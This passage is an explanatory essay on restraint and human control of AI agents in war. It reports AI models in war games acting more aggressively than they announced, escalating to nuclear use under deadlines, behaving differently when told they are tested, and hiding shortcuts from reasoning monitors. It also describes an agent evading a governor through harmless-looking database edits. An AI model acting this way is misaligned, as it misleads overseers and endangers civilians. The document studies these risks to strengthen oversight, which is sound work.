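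The survey measured attitudes rather than crimes, but its results make it hard to treat Thompson as a typical soldier. Armies still benefit from having some people like him. A leader who wants an atrocity must find many people willing to carry it out, and some may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat a coup. A thousand copies of one AI agent would probably all refuse such an order or all obey it. They would be better than human soldiers if they reliably refused, and much worse if they did not.

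### An ethical governor

Arkin's design is the best-known attempt to build restraint as an explicit set of rules. Its central part is the "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack and supplies what it knows about the target, such as its type, its location and how certain the identification is.
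2. The governor retrieves the rules that apply. Some are prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war, and others are obligations, which come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement.
3. If the attack would break any prohibition, the governor vetoes it.
4. If no obligation calls for the attack, the governor vetoes it too. The robot may not attack merely because nothing forbids it.
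5. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still achieve the military purpose.
6. If every combination would cause too much harm for the target's military value, the governor vetoes the attack. Otherwise it permits the attack with the combination it has found.

Arkin and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a case from Afghanistan. In 2006 an American drone found a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, but American forces did not strike because their rules barred attacks on cemeteries. In the simulation, the robot identified the fighters as a legitimate target, but the governor detected that they were in a cemetery and blocked the attack.

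A second component imitates guilt. After a strike, the robot compares the damage with what it had predicted, and unexpected harm to civilians raises a number that cannot fall during the mission. As the number passes successive thresholds, the robot loses access to its more destructive weapons, and eventually to all of them. Arkin does not suppose that the robot feels anything. Unlike a sanction, this works even if the robot has nothing to lose, but it takes effect only after the first people have died.

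Such a governor is easiest to build when an engineer can state the prohibition precisely. In a control room, software could refuse any command that would cut off both of a hospital's supply lines, whatever reason the agent gave. Many rules of war use words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which someone has to turn into numbers before the governor can use them. An officer who enters the military value of a weapons store has made a large part of the moral judgement. The governor then applies that judgement more consistently than a tired officer might.

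### Values from training

The companies that make language models mostly rely on training instead. A developer first describes how the model should behave. During training, the model produces many answers to sample requests, people or other models score the answers against the description, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model tends to answer in certain ways without having to consult the description, and developers hope this tendency will extend to situations the description doesn't cover.

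OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said it did this because models that take more consequential actions need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains the chain of command, in which OpenAI sets firm boundaries, an application's developer directs the model within them, and the user directs it within the developer's limits. Minimising harm means respecting OpenAI's boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

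OpenAI's Model Spec states an aim that an agent may not meet. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is still exploring ways to train them. The article also compares the approach with the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses. A buyer can inspect a governor's rules line by line, but must test a model to learn what its training has achieved.

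### Where each method fails

A sound rule gives a bad result when the facts are wrong. In the irrigation pipes case, Arkin's governor would have permitted the strike, because it applies its rules to sensor reports, and those reports identified a weapons store. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 90% helps only if the image-recognition software assigns lower confidence to its mistakes. A language model with excellent values would start from the same reports, although it might request another look at the building if its training had encouraged that. Both methods would benefit more from a second source of evidence that does not share the first one's faults, as radar did not share those of Petrov's satellites.

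The governor is less reliable in unforeseen cases. It can protect a cemetery only if someone has listed cemeteries as protected and marked that one on the map, and no list would include a warehouse where families took shelter yesterday. Arkin's requirement of a positive order gives some protection, since the robot attacks only what it has been ordered to attack, but an order to destroy every weapons store in a district would remove most of that protection. A language model has been trained on many accounts of families hiding in warehouses, so it might raise the possibility without a rule, but nobody can be sure beforehand that it will.

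How well values carry over to new cases depends partly on the training examples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. A model or a human reader would learn very little about a real weapons store with a family next door from an example of this kind, such as one in which an attack would kill a ward full of patients and achieve nothing.

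The two methods differ most when other instructions compete with the rule. DeBardeleben observes that the hard cases usually do have a rule, but it conflicts with the task. In the failing physics simulation, the instructions to finish the run and not to hide an error both influence the same model. A governor has no task of its own, so the benefits of completing the mission do not affect its verdict. Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers to avoid the burden of guarding them, would never weigh that burden if its governor had a rule about surrender and the aircraft recognised that the soldiers were surrendering.

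This strength is limited when the agent has many tools. A governor guards the weapon, but an agent might reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless. For example, it could change a building's database entry from "clinic" to "unknown" and propose the strike an hour later. An engineer would also have to place governors on the database and anything else that feeds the decision.

Training can also go wrong under competing pressures. If a developer penalises a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning them but still take them. An officer would then find the shortcuts harder to catch.

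Refusing an unlawful order is the most awkward case for trained values. The Model Spec makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation, and in war the commander's intent may be to destroy the target. The agent will refuse only if a boundary or its concern about harm prevails. Thompson's crew did not need a supplier's permission, but a company sets the agent's boundary in advance, without knowing the particular order. A government may object to a supplier having this power. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes such a dispute, in which Pentagon officials pressed Anthropic to remove safety guardrails from its model Claude on grounds of military necessity. Elected governments have a fair claim to decide how their armies fight, but if a government can have a restraint removed, that restraint is of little use against a crime the government itself has ordered.

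### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers think neither rules nor training could give an AI agent moral restraint. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two separate arguments against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015).

Their first argument is that nobody can codify morality. Any rule, such as one against deceiving people, has exceptions, and a list of exceptions would need exceptions of its own. People handle this by judging which considerations matter in each case. A machine that can only follow a list of rules will eventually make a moral mistake that a person of good judgement would have avoided.

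This is a serious objection to the governor but a weaker one to language models, which learn from examples rather than applying a list. People also acquire much of their moral judgement from examples. Purves and colleagues could reply that a model only imitates the results of judgement, and that genuine judgement requires some awareness of what matters and why. That may be true, but their first argument predicted mistakes, and tests can partly settle whether a good imitation makes more mistakes than a soldier does.

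Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. They compare it with a soldier who joins the army because he wants to kill people, but who obeys every order and kills only lawful targets. Many people would still think it wrong to send him to fight, because taking a life is serious enough that whoever does it should act for the right reasons. An autonomous weapon does not have his bad motives, but Purves and colleagues argue that it has no good ones either, since it cannot hold the beliefs and desires, or recognise the considerations, that acting for a reason requires. They allow that other considerations could outweigh this objection.

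The usual reply appeals to the victims. Suppose that in one campaign an army's soldiers would wrongfully kill thirty people and its machines only twenty. The ten people who would survive if the army used machines, and their families, would hardly want it to choose soldiers for their better motives. People already accept this reasoning in other settings. A self-driving car does not brake out of concern for pedestrians, but few pedestrians would prefer a driver who cared about them and was more likely to hit them.

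If the figures are reliable, the reply seems right. It is hard to explain to the ten why they should die for the sake of somebody else's state of mind. But a count of wrongful deaths leaves out the people soldiers could lawfully have killed but spared, such as the man with the trousers. If soldiers often show this kind of mercy, a machine could break the law less often and still kill more people. An army could program some mercy into its machines, for instance by forbidding attacks on anyone who is undressed or running away, though it might be unwilling to give up the military advantage.

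Motives also matter because they help predict what someone will do next. A soldier who enjoys killing is dangerous partly because nobody knows how he will behave when no rule applies or no one is watching. An AI agent whose good behaviour may depend on its instructions raises a similar worry, which researchers can investigate without deciding whether a machine can have reasons.

### Language models in simulated crises

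War-game experiments are the main evidence about how language models behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which AI agents ran rival nations in a simulation. All five models tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were difficult to predict. The agents tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

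In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither could see the other's current move.

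At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, by accident) |

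The games included accidents by design. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the player who took it knew that the escalation was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for most of 18 turns. On the nineteenth, close to defeat and a deadline, it chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. The model's restraint affected which targets it chose, but the model could not control what happened after the first launch.

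Deadlines seemed to make a great difference. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne suggests that training had given the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, but could not check this without access to OpenAI's training data. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

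In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in the nuclear range its actions were more aggressive than its announcements at least 60% of the time. A commander who relied on such an agent's stated plans would often have been misled about its nuclear decisions.

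The rules of the game explain some of this. A player gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than the opponent, and enough territory won the game outright. The victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, so a model that escalated may have been playing its assigned role well. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and there were no human players for comparison. People also take risks in games that they would not take if real cities were at stake.

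League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, did not find the same pattern. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a crisis over a disputed border. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, and the players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so nobody can tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. The peaceful runs offer little reassurance for a real headquarters, because it would give any agent it deployed an objective.

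Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced a crisis to a single move. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. In one version, the country was already winning and would win without launching. The instructions included its leaders' expectation of victory but nothing about civilians or ethics. In English, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended launching in all 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 40% of runs.

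Language affected whether some models launched. Sonnet never launched when given the same instructions in Japanese. When Touchent kept the instructions in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Moral language also seemed to go with restraint. In English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral words, such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model may produce both together.

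Touchent had presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The models may have recognised that nobody would die in a game, in which case the launches are weak evidence of how they would advise a real government. But the result also means that a refusal can disappear when someone describes the same decision differently, and an agent has no way to check for itself whether a war is real.

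Models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons in a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with no game to win, and asked them to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, though they threatened to use them in 8–22%. One of the eight, GPT-5.2, was also among the models that launched every time in Touchent's English version. The difference presumably comes from the task, since Touchent's instructions demanded victory and ruled out any retaliation.

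Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The five answers were the same for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An impatient commander could exploit this by asking again. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of nuclear use, but those humans could still receive inconsistent advice. An agent that selects targets for ordinary air strikes might be just as inconsistent.

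These results make it hard to treat a model's restraint as fixed. Küsters and Conradie conclude only that general-purpose models do not automatically develop restraint in high-stakes settings, and they accept that critics can dispute how closely simulations resemble real operations. The games are useful for identifying conditions that weaken restraint, such as deadlines and orders to win, which are both common in war. They are less useful for estimating how often a deployed agent would do something terrible.

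Another difficulty is that models behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model saw 32 combinations of forecasts about the probability of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model.

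The sentence also changed which forecasts influenced the models most. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

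Chupilkin does not infer that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence may have worked as an instruction to apply human values. If so, an army could include it in every request. But another sentence might cancel it, and a good result in an announced safety test would still be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system with the instructions, documents and tools it will have in service. The test would also have to look real to the agent, which is difficult for armed forces that label exercise messages "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

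## What must a human in the loop be able to do?

Armed forces and companies often promise that a person will approve an AI agent's gravest actions, because nobody can guarantee that the agent will remain restrained when it faces a deadline or an order to win. This promise leaves the person's role unclear. An officer who approves a strike might be there to catch the agent's mistakes, to apply moral judgement that the agent lacks, or to ensure that someone is accountable for the deaths. These roles require different abilities, and a person may fulfil one without fulfilling the others.

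### Three jobs that can come apart

Davidovic (2023, *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*) argues that people usually call for human control without stating its purpose, although the purpose determines where the human belongs. If the purpose is safety, only evidence can settle where to put the human, and the safest place may be far from the final decision. If the purpose is to have someone responsible, an institution has more freedom and could even choose the person arbitrarily, as long as the choice is clear. People who object that being killed by a machine violates human dignity need a human as the last link before the death, whether or not this makes the strike more accurate. Davidovic also mentions giving the people affected a say and reassuring the public, though the appearance of control might be enough to reassure the public.

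Suppose an army makes one duty officer responsible for every strike between midnight and eight in the morning. During the shift, an AI agent sends the officer sixty proposals, each with a one-line summary, and the officer approves them all. Investigators and bereaved families would know who was formally responsible, but the officer added no judgement, because the same strikes would have gone ahead if the software had approved its own proposals. Someone with no formal responsibility can still add judgement, such as a technician who notices that the satellite images are out of date and persuades someone to cancel a strike.

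Bode (2026), a professor of international politics, described the duty officer's situation to a United Nations meeting in Geneva as "nominal human control". Under nominal control, people seem to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them. The officer is also at risk of becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Tracking and tracing

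Meaningful human control is the usual name for a better standard than this, and governments are still arguing about it. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urged states to act now to preserve it. The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On this theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons, which a phobia does not, and is their own, which brainwashing prevents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to decisions that pass through several people and machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

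They call one condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. It would have to detect any children at the target and change its behaviour, and also register when there were none. A system can give right answers and still fail this test. One image-recognition program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

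The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

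Both conditions apply to the building that looks like a weapons store. The commander wants to destroy the weapons, but not if a family is sleeping there. The agent bases its proposal on drone images from Monday, and the officer approves the strike on Thursday. If nothing would have stopped the strike had a family moved in on Wednesday, the process fails the tracking condition. It fails even if the building turns out to contain only rockets, because the army was just lucky. But if the officer had asked for new images and would have refused on seeing signs of a family, such as washing on a line, the process as a whole would have responded to the commander's reasons, even though the agent did not.

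To illustrate tracing, suppose the programmers know that their software has never been tested on farm equipment, but assume the officer will check for it. The officer accepts responsibility for the strike, but believes the software can distinguish irrigation pipes from rocket tubes. Nobody both knows about the missing tests and accepts responsibility for the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such a case leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone has acted in good faith. The army could close the gap by training the officer on the software's known failures, or by requiring an engineer who knows them to share responsibility for its deployment.

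Human approval is therefore not enough for meaningful control, and on this account it may not be necessary either. A carefully confined weapon could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving the individual attack. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. That control makes the commander easier to convict but doesn't protect the victims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably it must do so, because the answers depend on the setting and on disputed moral views.

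### What real approval requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more practical standard in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job. They hold that the first three together make the overseer morally responsible. If they are right, an army cannot make the duty officer morally responsible just by listing them on a roster.

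For an officer approving a strike, these requirements lead to five practical conditions. The first is access to information that has not come through the agent. If the agent chose the images, wrote the summary and calculated the confidence score, studying them more closely may reveal an inconsistency but will not show what the agent left out. Bode recommends letting users check an AI system's output against other data and intelligence. People who see the system's answer first tend to notice evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could make up their own minds before seeing the answer.

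The officer also needs time, which depends partly on staffing. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, a twenty-minute review of each target would take 113 hours a day, or fifteen officers working eight-hour shifts. Two independent reviews of every target would take twenty-nine officers. A large air force could probably find that many, so if its reviews last only seconds, it may have chosen speed. More staff would not help if the target is a vehicle that will disappear within a minute. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), developed with 49 specialists and other stakeholders, recommends ways to slow a system down and suggests having several operators review a targeting decision.

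A competent overseer knows both the subject and the mistakes the agent tends to make. Sterz and colleagues report that people can become better at recognising a system's errors if their training includes examples of them. Even a well-trained person may stop paying attention during a long, uneventful shift, or after the system has been right for months.

Authority to refuse means that a refusal stops the strike. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that an organisation routinely ignores. A refusal is also a pseudo-option if the agent can send the same proposal to another officer. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the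 crash. Taking away the choice may therefore weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

Finally, refusing should be no harder for the officer than approving. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. An army could avoid this by requiring the same short written explanation for approvals and refusals. It could also assign reviews to officers who aren't responsible for meeting the day's quota of strikes, since that responsibility would give them a reason to approve.

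The same conditions apply in the control room.

| Condition | Approving the strike | Approving the switching action |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Images or reports that the agent did not select | Readings taken directly from the line's meters |
| Time | Enough to request another look at the building | Enough to compare another way of shifting the load before the line fails |
| Competence | Knowing that the software can confuse pipes with rocket tubes | Knowing when the agent's simulator is unreliable |
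| Authority to refuse | The building stays off the target list unless new evidence appears | The breaker stays closed |
| No penalty for refusing | Superiors do not judge the officer by the number of strikes | The company does not punish a reasonable refusal that leads to an outage |

Information is probably easier to provide in the control room, where the meters already exist, but time is harder to provide because the overloaded line may soon fail.

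### When the agent chooses the evidence

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that agents built on language models can take over the important judgements before any human sees a recommendation. Her main example is data fusion, which means combining reports from many sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Lattice, made by the American defence company Anduril, already does this with data from thousands of sensors. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language-model agent, but she expects armies to use such agents for data fusion because they can pursue goals nobody programmed in advance. A commander might tell an agent in plain language that one of several trucks holds a hostage and ask which one. The agent could find that three cameras had recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probability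 for each truck.

Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this kind of task, and argues that each also takes a decision away from people. The first is initiative. The agent decides which drone to send, whether it has enough evidence, and when to consult a human. Older software consults people at fixed thresholds that engineers set. Engineers can give an LLM agent the same kind of rule, but the model has to interpret it.

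Interpretation, the second feature, lets the agent make sense of material that doesn't fit a standard format, such as a patrol's written report or an intercepted message, and resolve conflicts between sources. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, the agent may conclude that both detected the same truck. An officer who sees one truck on the screen may never learn that there was any doubt. The language model's workings are also opaque and partly random, so it may be impossible to find out later why it reached that conclusion.

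Goal-directed behaviour means the agent divides an order into smaller goals and changes their priority as events unfold. An order to maintain air superiority over an area might become tasks such as watching certain roads and identifying new aircraft. The commander did not choose these tasks, and they may no longer reflect what the commander wanted. Lastly, the agent has a dynamic memory, which it updates and uses in later decisions. Its memory might include a case where tree shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it might accept a less certain match today. Two situations that look identical to an officer could therefore lead to different recommendations, and the officer could not easily tell whether the difference came from extra information or a mistake.

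*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues similarly that military AI in general constrains human judgement before the person decides, by ranking, framing and narrowing the information. Davidovic goes further. She argues that human judgement must, at minimum, be among the main things people would mention when asked to explain and justify the outcome, and she thinks these agents cannot meet that standard. A human's approval is not enough, even if the strike would not have happened without it. The reason an army hit one truck and not another usually lies in the data about the trucks, which here the agent has selected and interpreted.

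One objection is that people exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. Davidovic agrees that a human need not make every decision. But she thinks an agent that sets its own smaller goals and revises them using its memory can move so far from its developers' and commanders' intentions that those intentions no longer explain its actions. A critic might instead propose real-time human supervision. Davidovic replies that the agent takes too many steps for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret them. She leaves open whether such indirect supervision could be enough.

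Davidovic uses a comparison to answer the most obvious objection, that a human still makes the final decision to strike. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect owns the same type of gun as the murderer and that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. People would explain the mistake by pointing to the missing video, not to the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

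This argument is convincing for an officer who sees only what the agent has selected. But a prosecutor can ask the suspect for an alibi, and a defence lawyer will look for the video. An officer with a separate view of the target can similarly look for evidence the agent left out. If that officer would have refused the strike on seeing a family at the door, the officer's judgement is part of the reason it went ahead. However, an agent may draw on thousands of sources, and an officer can check only a few of its conclusions.

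Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to leave out. Replacing those analysts with an agent makes it harder to find a person who made those choices and can answer for them, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more mistakes. Davidovic's argument therefore seems stronger on responsibility than on safety.

Her claim covers only some uses of agents, mainly data fusion and battle management in operations that may kill people, under present and foreseeable conditions. She accepts that other military uses may be compatible with human control, and that human involvement can reduce the risks of simpler tools, such as programs that recognise objects. She concludes that armies cannot justifiably use agents for the tasks she criticises, but considers a ban unrealistic because armies are already adopting them. She recommends that governments rely less on human approval as a safeguard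 for these tasks and develop better tests, along with limits that no language model interprets. Arkin's governor would be one such limit.

### Moving the judgement earlier

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Santoro (2026) argues that a last-moment override is least reliable where people most want one. In traffic management, errors are visible and someone can often correct them. In combat, an officer has little time and incomplete information, and cannot undo a death. Santoro gives the example of a warning that links an attack to a white van. A white van that then appears may contain explosives or an ordinary family. Soldiers look for clues in how it moves and where it has been, but Santoro argues that if such clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model.

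Any rule for attacking the van has to balance two errors, missing a real threat and killing harmless people. In a simple version, an army should attack only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

where *p* is the probability that the van is a threat, *M* is the harm from letting a real threat escape, and *K* is the harm from attacking a harmless van. If the army regards *K* as nine times as bad as *M*, *p* must be above 90%. A soldier whose friend died in an ambush that morning might attack at 60%. Santoro would have political leaders and senior commanders settle the balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with the soldier's state of mind.

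Once the system is in use, Santoro wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unexpected change in the pattern of its attacks, rather than second-guess each attack. Everyone who designed, bought, tested or deployed the system would be accountable in proportion to their fault. At a United Nations session on autonomous weapons in 2026, one delegation took a position between Santoro's approach and last-minute human approval. It held that the critical judgement is complete once a human has determined the specific target, even if the attack comes later.

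The main reply is that nobody can foresee every case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, who holds that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it begins. A 90% threshold cannot help if nobody told the model that vans decorated with ribbons are probably going to a wedding. Santoro anticipates this reply and doubts that a single operator under extreme pressure would handle a new situation better than a model trained on extensive data. That may be true of classifying the van, but a person who merely finds the situation strange can decide to wait. Engineers can also program a system to wait, but this works only if the system can detect that the situation is unfamiliar, and models sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers.

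Santoro's argument also depends on the operator having "no more information than the system itself possesses". Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because it did not match how he expected a nuclear war to begin. An officer who can call a patrol that searched the van an hour ago has a good reason to overrule the software. The argument for moving judgement earlier is therefore strongest where the operator has no independent information.

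It also matters whether the human can only veto the system's proposals or can also act against its advice. An officer who vetoes a proposed strike may let a real threat escape, which can lead to deaths. An officer who orders a strike that the system advised against may kill people who would otherwise have been safe. An army that cares most about avoiding wrongful killings could let officers veto strikes but not order them against the system's advice, which would protect civilians from both the software's errors and some of the officer's. This rule would not suit the control room, where refusing to open a breaker can itself cause a blackout.

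Watching for patterns is a weak safeguard when each error may kill someone. If a fault raises the share of mistaken strikes from 5% to 10%, an operator should expect two mistakes in the next twenty strikes instead of one. Few people would notice the difference, even if someone had checked who was killed. The method is better suited to small, frequent adjustments in a power network.

Limits set before deployment and approval of each action can support each other. A commander who confines an agent to a small area and a few types of target leaves the approving officer fewer proposals to examine and more time for each. The AutoPractices Project warns that commanders may think they have more control than they do, because people earlier in the process have already narrowed the commanders' choices. If an officer had twenty seconds and only the agent's summary to go on, the real decision was probably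 the commander's choice to deploy the agent on those terms, and an inquiry should begin by questioning the commander.

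## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Even an officer with the time, information and authority to refuse a strike may approve a bad one, because people often accept a machine's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. A control-room operator, for example, might ignore a correct warning about an overloaded power line.

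### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft, then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed teammate made a suggestion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training, and whether its suggestion was right.

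Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with a moderate AI background relied on the AI most. They switched their answers after 25% of its suggestions, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who had misjudged all five practice aircraft switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had judged all five correctly.

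The suggestion was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake, and these figures are better evidence of who relies on advice than of who is misled by it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring automation bias itself. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

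Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for civilians, but these figures probably exaggerate their distrust. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds should have included it. The paper counts 516, close to that total, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer and the cadet had no reason to switch.

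Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, judging 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians judged 52% correctly, which is about chance. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the test three years later than the civilians. A proper test of training would assign some cadets to it at random. The cadets sensibly switched nearly twice as often when the teammate had finished its testing as when it had not, while the civilians switched at about the same rate in both cases.

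### Doctors and language models

Medical experiments come closer to the work of an experienced officer, because the participants are professionals doing a familiar job. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. The key question was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not change how often the AI misled the experts, but when they were misled, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

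The experts in that study, like the participants in the aircraft studies, gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. Showing the advice from the start may have a larger effect. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the system's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists went from 82% to about 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts often followed wrong advice that they could have rejected by relying on the mammogram.

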